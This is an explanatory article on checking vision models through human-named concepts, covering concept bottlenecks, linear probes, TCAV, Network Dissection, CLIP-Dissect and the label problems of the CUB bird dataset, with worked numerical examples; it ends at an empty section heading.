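# Checking vision models through human-named concepts: concept probes, concept bottlenecks and the effect of vocabulary size

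## What does it mean to check a vision model through named concepts?

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray. Current vision models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure uses example images to set these numbers and make the final answers more accurate, but it doesn't label the intermediate values with words. A person who looks at those values to find out why the model answered "severe arthritis" therefore sees only numbers.

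Concept-based methods try to link what a vision model computes to concepts, which are properties that a person can name and judge in an image, such as "striped" or "yellow beak". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the motivating example of a radiologist using a model that grades knee arthritis. She wants to know whether the model found a bone spur, and whether its grade would change if she told it that there was one. The paper cites work on faces and animals from 2009 in which models already made decisions through named properties. Networks trained to go straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate, but Koh and colleagues brought named properties back for modern networks.

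### From a photograph to a species

The running example is a photograph of a male northern cardinal perched on a snowy branch, seen from the side. Its red breast, crest and thick, cone-shaped beak are visible, but the tree trunk hides its tail.

The largest part of the model, the backbone, turns this photograph into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, where d is often several hundred or a few thousand. Each number is the activation of one internal unit, and researchers also call the whole list an activation. They usually take a backbone that someone else has trained and keep it frozen.

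A final layer then turns the vector into a class. The simplest version is a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products, then it picks the class with the highest sum. Suppose the vector has only three numbers, (2, 0, 1). If the weights are (1.5, −1, 0.5) for "cardinal" and (0.5, 2, 1) for "goldfinch", the sums are 3.5 and 2, so the model predicts "cardinal".

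Units like those three mostly don't stand for single concepts such as "red" or "yellow". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that appears to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a unit in ResNet-50, another common image network, that covers polka dots and metal textures. One explanation is that networks spread each feature over many units, so a concept corresponds to a weighted combination of units rather than to a single unit. The number of concepts per unit also depends on the words available. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a unit for "airplane" and "airport" has two meanings or one, depending on whether the observer thinks of "aviation". Some of what a network computes may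 have no human name, and any method that starts from a list of words will miss it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, includes this possibility of unnamed concepts in its definition of a concept.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1 even though the second is twice as long, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have similarity 0. A plain weighted sum also grows with the length of the vectors, and this effect can be large. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that in a standard concept-based bird classifier, length explained 99.7% of the variance in concept scores and direction only 0.3%. When they removed the effect of length, species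 accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. A high score for "red breast" in such a model may therefore have little to do with how well the image matches the concept.

The other tool is the vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text. The best-known example, CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings the vector of an image close to the vector of a caption that fits it. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a phrase's vector then serves as the image's score for that phrase. The cardinal photograph might get 0.29 for "a bird with a red breast" and 0.21 for "a bird with a blue breast" (invented numbers). Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compute concept scores this way and then rescale them by their average and spread over the training images. The method needs no human labels, so it is practical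 for long lists of concepts. But the score measures how well a phrase fits the picture as a whole, and calculating it doesn't require the model to find the bird's breast.

A method's vocabulary is the full list of named concepts it uses, and K is the number of concepts in that list. K can be four, as in the example below, or several thousand.

### Probing a finished model, or building a bottleneck

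Probing doesn't change the model, which still computes the species from the whole activation vector. A researcher collects images of birds with and without red breasts, runs them through the backbone, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to separate the two groups by their activations. A linear probe also yields a direction in activation space, called the concept activation vector. On the cardinal photograph, the probe might return 0.94 for "red breast". Koh and colleagues stress that even when a combination of units predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the model's answer.

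A concept bottleneck model closes that gap by design. It first gives every concept in the vocabulary a score and then predicts the class from those scores alone. For the cardinal, with K = 4, the scores might be:

| Concept | Score | Visible in the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0.96 | yes |
| crest | 0.91 | yes |
| cone-shaped beak | 0.88 | yes |
| red tail | 0.93 | no, the trunk hides it |

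The final classifier receives only these four numbers. A person can overwrite one of them and recompute the predicted species, which is called an intervention.

A bottleneck is stronger than a probe in one respect, because the decision does pass through the list of concepts. But a concept's score may still depend on something other than that concept. In the last row, the tail scores 0.93 although it isn't visible, so the score must come from something else. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) make this their central complaint about standard bottlenecks in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*. A score labelled "has stripes" may rest on background or correlated texture, and the user has no direct way to find out.

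### Four claims inside the word "checkable"

When someone calls a model checkable through its concepts, they may mean any of four things:

- The concept score is right on the images that matter.
- The class decision depends only on the named content.
- Correcting a score changes the decision as a knowledgeable person would expect.
- A person can inspect all of it in the time available.

The four claims don't include classification accuracy, and a model can name the species well or badly whether or not they hold. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that the field usually reports three measures: accuracy on the task, accuracy on the concepts, and how much the task prediction improves as people supply correct concept values. Concept accuracy and the response to corrections are partly relevant to the four claims, but none of the three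 measures covers the inspector's time.

Researchers normally report the correctness of concept scores as an average over a test set. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can have high concept accuracy if the test set is skewed. For example, if nearly every red-breasted bird in the data sits on a snowy branch, a snow detector will score well as a detector of red breasts. Distinguishing the two detectors requires images with only one of the two features, such as a brown bird in snow. These images test grounding, the degree to which a score responds to the named property itself.

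A bottleneck guarantees that the decision depends on the concept scores, but the scores can carry information beyond what their names describe. This extra information is called leakage, and researchers disagree about whether a useful model should be entirely free of it. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a vocabulary without "scales": a classifier that has to recognise reptiles using only the listed concepts will do so poorly. He concludes that some leakage is worth having when the vocabulary is incomplete. That is a reasonable argument for allowing leakage in a useful model, but a person who reads the model's concept scores still sees only part of the reason for its answer.

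Corrections depend on both of these. Saralajew and colleagues describe how this works for a score labelled "curved beak" that actually follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image. The final classifier learns to treat the score as evidence of species. If a person looks at the beak and enters a corrected value, that number doesn't mean what the classifier learned the score to mean, so its effect may not reflect the person's judgement about the beak. Any correction is also limited in what it can show. Koh and colleagues point out that an intervention changes a value inside the model, so it reveals how the model combines its concepts, which may differ from how breast colour and species relate in nature.

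At five seconds per concept, a person needs a little over nine minutes to compare 112 concept scores with one photograph, not counting the time to check the weights that connect those scores to the species.

In practice, some of these claims can hold for a model while others fail. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compared ten architectures on six design features and properties, including protection against leakage, and none had all six.

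### A perfect classifier that fails all four

A hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 2,000 concepts illustrates the separation. It identifies 200 bird species without error. Its backbone recognises the species directly, and its concept layer then looks up that species in a table and returns 0.97 for every concept typical of it and 0.03 for every other concept. The layer also adds a tiny amount to the "red breast" score to encode the species number, so species 17, the cardinal, gets 0.97017. The final classifier uses only the last three digits of that score.

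This model still scores "red breast" at 0.97 for a female cardinal, which is mostly brown, so the score is wrong on the kind of image for which someone would consult it. Correcting the score for "crest" changes nothing because the classifier ignores it. The decision depends on a code that no concept name describes, and setting "red breast" to 0 for the brown female erases that code, so the model no longer returns a meaningful species. At five seconds per concept, a person would need more than two and three-quarter hours to inspect one photograph.

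No one would build this deliberately. The lookup table, however, is close to something that the field's standard data can reward.

### The bird dataset and its labels

That dataset is CUB-200-2011, usually called CUB. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo site Flickr. They took a vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups from an online tool for identifying birds; the group for belly colour alone has 15 options. Paid online workers marked the attributes and the positions of 15 body parts in every image. The part positions make CUB unusually useful for checking concepts, because a researcher can test whether a score for wing colour responds to the wing. Species accuracy on CUB calls for caution, because Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that the test images may overlap with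 the Flickr images on which many backbones were trained.

The attribute labels are noisy. According to Koh and colleagues, each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might tick a red belly where another would tick a reddish-brown one. They therefore replaced the labels with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the cardinal photographs carry the label "red breast", every cardinal photograph gets it. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which cut the number of concepts from 312 to 112. Much later work follows the same procedure, including *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which notes that the vote improves overall performance but can harm fairness in some cases.

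This scheme labels the brown female as having a red breast and the bird behind the trunk as having the tail most cardinals have. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions for hidden parts and for differences in sex and age, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels match the per-image labels on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when only the labels that workers marked with the highest certainty count. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present and the species label marks it as absent.

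Species-level concept labels cannot be used to tell whether a model is looking up concepts by species. All images of a species share one row of labels, so a model that recognises the species and copies out the row gets 100% concept accuracy without checking the image for any of the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard bottleneck on species-level labels and got 94.8% concept accuracy; the same architecture trained and tested on per-image labels got 80.2%. They argue that a model that followed the visible evidence would match the species-level labels only about 82% of the time, so anything far above this must come from cues to the species. This argument is somewhat too strong, because some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels is worker error, which the vote corrects. A model that sees a red breast the worker missed would be right to agree with the species-level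 label. But the labels also disagree when a tail is hidden or a female is brown, and a model that scores near 95% must be matching the species-level labels in most of these cases too.

The per-image labels also give a rough estimate of how well the 112 concepts predict the species. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only these human labels, and the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the bottleneck trained on species labels. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because an image may show legitimate gradations, such as a particular shade of red, that a yes-or-no label leaves out. They treat 37% as the middle of a plausible range for a model that uses only the annotated concepts, and accuracy far above it as a reason to look for the source of the extra accuracy.

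## How is a trained vision model probed for a named concept?

A linear probe has a weight for each unit in one layer and a threshold. It classifies an image as containing the concept when the weighted sum of the image's activations in that layer exceeds the threshold. Fitting the probe means choosing weights and a threshold that separate images with the concept from images without it.

A layer with only two units can illustrate the calculation. Suppose four photographs of red-breasted birds have the activations (3, 5), (5, 5), (4, 4) and (4, 6), and four random photographs have (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). A simple way to fit the classifier is to draw the boundary halfway between these averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. That line has the direction (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the weights (0.6, 0.8). The halfway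 point is (2.5, 3), and its weighted sum, 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9, is the threshold. If the photograph of the cardinal has the activation (5, 3), its weighted sum is 5.4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the bird as red-breasted.

The direction (0.6, 0.8) is the concept activation vector. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained such probes at successive layers of an image classifier. Their probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for people and objects became more accurate in the later layers. If a probe is accurate, the layer contains enough information to separate the two groups of images, but the rest of the model may not use that information.

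### TCAV: from a direction to a class

Kim and colleagues therefore added a second step, which they called TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It uses the logit, the score that a classifier computes for a class before it converts scores into probabilities. The idea is to move an image's activation a tiny distance along the concept activation vector and see whether the logit goes up or down. Let f(x) be the activation of image x at the chosen layer, h the function that turns this activation into the logit of the class, and v the concept activation vector with length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept on that image is then

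S(x) = (h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))) / ε as ε shrinks to 0, which equals ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how steeply the logit rises with each unit's activation, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images on which this number is positive:

TCAV score = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

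To continue the example, call the two activations a and b, and suppose the logit for "cardinal" is a + 3b − b²/2. It rises with b until b reaches 3 and falls after that, and its gradient is (1, 3 − b). Four photographs of cardinals then give these values:

| Activation (a, b) | Probe's sum (threshold 3.9) | Gradient | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.4 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| (4, 2) | 4.0 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
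| (6, 1) | 4.4 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| (3, 5) | 5.8 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

The sensitivity is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The probe classifies all four as having a red breast. Its sum is largest for the last photograph, but there a step towards "red breast" lowers the cardinal logit.

The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.6 has the same weight as 2.2. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the sizes into account. The score also depends on the layer. In most classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so the gradient there is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

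Any two sets of images produce some boundary, even if both are random, so a concept's direction may be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, the value expected for a meaningless direction. They use a two-sided t-test and halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. A concept that passes has a consistent effect, but the effect may be small. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average score of 0.53 is enough to pass.

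Kim and colleagues found high scores for "red" on fire engines, "striped" on zebras and "female" on aprons, although the networks had not been trained on labels for any of these concepts. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have similar directions. To find a direction that separates two such concepts, the user can replace the random images with images of the other concept.

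These findings are plausible, but that is weak evidence when nobody knows what the network uses. Kim and colleagues therefore tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on the picture they could measure. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in the image, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then used accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture than on the word, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, networks trained with captions that were more often wrong relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher too. Fifty online workers also tried to judge which concept mattered more from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction. They were right 52% of the time, when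 guessing would give 50%.

Kim and colleagues used TCAV to examine a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model's grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV only measures a model and provides no way to change it.

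### Network Dissection: a name for each unit

Whereas a TCAV user picks a concept and looks for its direction, Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) takes each unit of a network and searches a fixed list for the concept that fits it best. The method was designed for convolutional networks, in which a unit computes an activation at many positions in the image. These activations form a coarse map of where the unit responds, which the method compares with outlines that people have drawn around the things in the picture.

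The outlines come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but the paper reports 1,197 concepts, probably because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. Software assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

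For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all Broden images. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold. Then they measure how well this region M overlaps with the outlined region L of a concept, using a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a region. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, the denominator is the number in at least one of them, and both sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant category. In the grid below, H marks pixels only in the human outline, U marks pixels only in the unit's region, and B marks pixels in both.

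```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  H  H  B  U  .
.  H  B  B  U  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

Three pixels are in both regions and eight are in at least one, so the IoU for this image is 3/8, or 0.375. If the unit also responds to four pixels of a second image in which the concept doesn't appear, the totals become 3 and 12, and the IoU falls to 0.25.

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units get names but not how the networks rank. The cut-off looks very low partly because a unit's region covers only 0.5% of the dataset's pixels. If an object covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when the unit's whole region lies on the object. But 0.04 is lenient for small concepts. If the concept also covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit can reach the cut-off with only about 8% of its region on the concept.

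Human raters checked the names that Network Dissection gave to units in AlexNet, an early image classifier that Bau and colleagues had trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, the raters endorsed a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194 units, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's names and, on a second rating, 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the 194 units by type and counted 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 units that people could describe were for colours.

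Units in larger networks matched more concepts. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The units matched 93 distinct concepts (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours), and several units sometimes matched the same concept. One unit responded to airplanes with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.09, although the training labels included only places such as "runway" and "hangar". A simple threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% accuracy, with both groups weighted equally.

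Naming a unit doesn't show that the network uses it, so the researchers also switched units off. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four were set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 scene categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

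Network Dissection assumes that single units are the right things to name. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating AlexNet's activation space, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. A rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore placed some concepts on individual units, where Network Dissection can find them. A linear probe would do equally well before and after the rotation, because its weights can rotate along with the activations, so a probe is the better tool for a concept that the network spreads over many units.

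The method is also limited by its fixed list of concepts. If a unit responds to something outside Broden, the method either leaves it unnamed or gives it the name of the listed concept that overlaps best. For instance, raters described one AlexNet unit as a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered".

### CLIP-Dissect: any list of words

Adding a concept to Broden means outlining it in many photographs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this work by using CLIP to match words to images. The method requires the network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. Changing the vocabulary only requires editing a text file.

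The procedure has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image against every word.
2. The network processes the same images, and for each unit the method averages the activation map into one number per image.
3. The method gives each unit the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activations.

The way the last step measures a match greatly affects accuracy. In a test with known answers, Oikarinen and Weng named 15.9% of the units correctly using cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers, and 95.0% using a function called SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information).

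SoftWPMI first converts CLIP's scores for each image into probabilities over all the words. Let pᵢ be the probability of the word t for image i. Let bᵢ be the degree to which image i counts as an example of what the unit detects. Oikarinen and Weng set b to 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, let it fall evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth image, and set it to 0 for all others. The similarity between the unit and the word is

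sim(t) = Σᵢ log(1 + bᵢ(pᵢ − 1)) − λ log p(t)

An image with b = 0 contributes log 1, which is 0, so only the top hundred images affect the sum. If CLIP gives the word a probability of 0 for the top image, the sum drops by 6.2, the size of log 0.002. For the hundredth image, the same mismatch lowers the sum by only 3.5, because that image is less certain to belong among the examples. The second term corrects for words that fit everything. To get p(t), the method multiplies 1 + bᵢ(pᵢ − 1) over the images for each unit in the layer, then averages the products over the units. A word like "photo" might fit the top images of every unit, so its p(t) would be high and subtracting the second term would lower its rank. The weight λ is 1 in the experiments.

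The test with known answers used the final layer of ResNet-50, where each of the 1,000 units stands for one class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. CLIP-Dissect named 95.0% of these units correctly when the word list was the 1,000 class names and the images came from ImageNet. With images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, it named 46.2% correctly. Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a scene-recognition network, using the Broden vocabulary for both. CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of the units exactly and Network Dissection 43.82%, even though only Network Dissection had access to the human outlines. General word lists may not contain the exact class name, so for these they measured how close the chosen word was in meaning. Closeness improved as the list grew from 3,000 to 20,000 words, though a longer list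 also offers more chance matches.

Names for final-layer units are easy to check because training assigns each unit a known name. Hidden units have no such reference, so two evaluators judged whether the names fitted by looking at the ten most activating images for 50 random units in each of five layers in two networks. Counting "maybe" as half, the names scored 65.5% on average, ranging from 41% in one middle layer to 81.5% in one early layer. In a larger survey, online workers rated the names 3.57 out of 5 and randomly chosen words 2.61, which suggests that some of their agreement with the names came from generous rating.

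Some of CLIP-Dissect's errors come from averaging the activation map, which discards the positions that Network Dissection relies on. CLIP-Dissect named one unit "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and missed that another unit responded to white backgrounds. It can also name a unit correctly without any picture of the concept. CIFAR-100 contains no birds, yet with its images the method correctly named 22 of the 59 bird units in ResNet-50's final layer, including two heron units that it identified from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful to a researcher with few images, but anyone checking the name "heron" would find no herons in the pictures used to choose it.

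### From human outlines to labels made by models

The three methods need different things from the user and produce different results:

| Method | Where the concept labels come from | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | images that the user collects for one concept | the share of a class's images on which the concept's direction raises the logit |
| Network Dissection | outlines by people for about 1,200 concepts | a name and an overlap score for each unit that passes the cut-off |
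| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP's scores for any list of words | a name and a similarity score for each unit |

The move away from human labels began with Network Dissection. Its 2020 study of VGG-16 used a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each thing in an image, to outline 1,825 concepts. CLIP-Dissect then removed the need for outlines and named all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. The drawback is that errors are harder to trace. Anyone can open a Broden image and check whether a leg is outlined correctly, but a high CLIP score comes with no explanation, and CLIP's confusions carry over into the names.

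Later researchers have mostly kept the models and tried to improve the evidence given to them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduced Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model captions the parts of images that activate a unit and a language model summarises the captions. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses units that need a combination of concepts from an open vocabulary to describe them. The methods are also no longer limited to single units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats anything that yields one number per image as a unit, including concept activation vectors, concept scores in a bottleneck and the features of sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations using a learned dictionary).

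Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address a specific cause of wrong names. Cats often sit in cardboard boxes, so a unit that detects cartons may have many cats among its top images, and a method that looks only at those images may call it "cat". They pair each top image with one that CLIP considers similar but that activates the unit less than average, such as a cat without a box. Then they subtract what the two have in common. If u is CLIP's vector for the top image and w its vector for the contrasting image, both with length 1, the corrected vector is

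u − γ(u · w)w

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Imagine that the first coordinate measures "carton" and the second "cat", with u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (0, 1). Without the correction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.4) and "carton" wins. The method adds up the corrected vectors, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and picks the phrase whose CLIP vector matches the total best. Bouanani and colleagues report more faithful and more specific names than earlier methods produced, including in a case study on melanoma. A large γ has a cost, because it can also remove part of the true concept when that concept resembles the distraction.

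*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed name for a unit on new pictures. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. A language model takes these names and their scores and proposes a new name. An image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the name's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more general name, and the method keeps the highest-scoring name. For one unit, the process began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". For a quarter of the units on average, the final name came from the language model rather than the class names, which suggests how often a fixed list lacks the best available word.

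Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the methods on six combinations of network and training data. They measured how reliably a unit's activation separates generated pictures of its assigned concept from unrelated pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84, INVERT 0.82 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76. INVERT searches labelled data for concepts and logical combinations of them. A software fault lowered Describe-and-Dissect's scores on two of the six combinations. The comparison also favours LINE, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge, because LINE picks names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit and the test also uses generated pictures. LINE's score fell when they gave it a different image generator from the one used in the test, but it was still the highest.

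They therefore ran a second test on real images. SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, scored how well each image fit the unit's name, and they calculated the correlation between these scores and the unit's activations. LINE again came first overall, but only narrowly ahead of Describe-and-Dissect. If the scale printed with the results is right, LINE's average correlation was about 0.05, out of a maximum of 1. SigLIP's mistakes may partly explain the low correlation, but even the best available name predicted very little of how strongly a unit responded across the whole set of images.

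## What does a successful probe prove?

Suppose a probe for "red breast" is right on 94% of new photographs. Such high accuracy is good evidence that the concept is readable, meaning that a linear classifier can work out from the activations whether the breast is red. It is weak evidence that the probe's direction is specific, meaning that it responds to red breasts and not to something that tends to accompany them, such as snow or a particular species. It is also weak evidence that the model uses this direction to name the bird.

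### Why almost any labels can be separated

Accuracy on the training images isn't even evidence that a concept is readable. Take a layer with two units and three photographs with the activations (2, 1), (4, 1) and (2, 3), and suppose someone took only the first of them on a Tuesday. A probe for "taken on a Tuesday" has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a constant c. It separates the photographs if

2w₁ + w₂ + c = 1
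4w₁ + w₂ + c = −1
2w₁ + 3w₂ + c = −1

The solution is w₁ = −1, w₂ = −1 and c = 4. Other labels would change only the right-hand sides, so the three equations would still have a solution. Adding a fourth photograph at (4, 3) makes some labels impossible to fit. No probe can separate (2, 1) and (4, 3) from the other two, because both pairs add up to (6, 4) and so get the same total output.

A probe on a layer with d units has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can fit any labels on up to d + 1 images, unless their activations happen to line up. For a layer with 2,048 units, the limit is 2,049 images, and many researchers train probes on about a hundred. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in the network ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but average accuracy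 on new images was 81%.

Testing on new images would show that the Tuesday probe does no better than guessing, but a probe that gets the right answer from the wrong feature can still pass.

### Control tasks and random baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this in language models. Their probes took the vector that a model called ELMo computes for each word in a sentence and predicted the word's part of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

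| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

A control task for birds could give each species a random label. If a probe trained on CUB's species-level labels for "red breast" gets 95% on new photographs, and a control probe gets 93% on the random labels, the real probe might be recognising the species and ignoring the breast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that low selectivity doesn't prove this, but it leaves the researcher unable to tell.

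A stricter control would shuffle per-image labels among photographs of the same species, to measure what the probe detects beyond the species. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both ideas to language models, where the possible shortcut is position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes beat the control in which labels were shuffled within each position.

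*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but a control task gives it only one label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results support this second objection, because selectivity depended on the layer as well as the probe. Their linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 in ELMo's first layer and 31.4 in the second, and they suggest that words are easier to identify in the first.

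TCAV's significance test serves a similar purpose. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares each score with the average score for directions fitted to random images in the same layer, rather than with 0.5. Neither version of the test detects a direction that corresponds to the wrong concept.

### Directions that follow the wrong concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained concept probes without any images of the concept. For "horse", they collected 50 pictures without horses that an ordinary probe had misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other pictures without horses. Across the 148 concepts, these probes classified 74% of new images correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the directions for "sink"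 and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. They conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features.

That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The second probe's positive examples were all images that the ordinary probe had classified as "horse", so the two directions would be similar even if the ordinary probe's direction tracked horses and its mistakes were random. Maps of the image regions that raise a probe's score are better evidence. They show that the "building" score often depended on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because those corners show whether there is sky.

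Nicolson and colleagues studied the problem in artificial images of simple shapes, where they could control which concepts occurred together. In one version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. A network trained on it had a high TCAV score for "red" on the class "striped triangles", even though colour does not define that class. When any shape could be any colour, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers.

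For example, suppose one unit measures redness and another measures how triangular a shape is, and the logit depends only on the second, so its gradient is (0, 1). Most red things in the probe's images are triangles, so the probe finds the direction (0.8, 0.6) for "red". The sensitivity is then 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 on every image, and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, although redness doesn't affect the logit. Subtracting the part of the direction that points towards "triangle" leaves (0.8, 0), and the sensitivity falls to 0.

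Nicolson and colleagues' network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, which shows that it didn't need red. They believe this means it didn't use red, but it may still have done so, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in that dataset.

A direction can also depend on position. When the example images showed stripes only on the left, the probe found a direction for stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used this to show that a network was sensitive to where stripes appeared. The same effect can mislead someone who doesn't expect it, for instance if every example photograph has the bird in the middle.

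### One model, two sets of pictures

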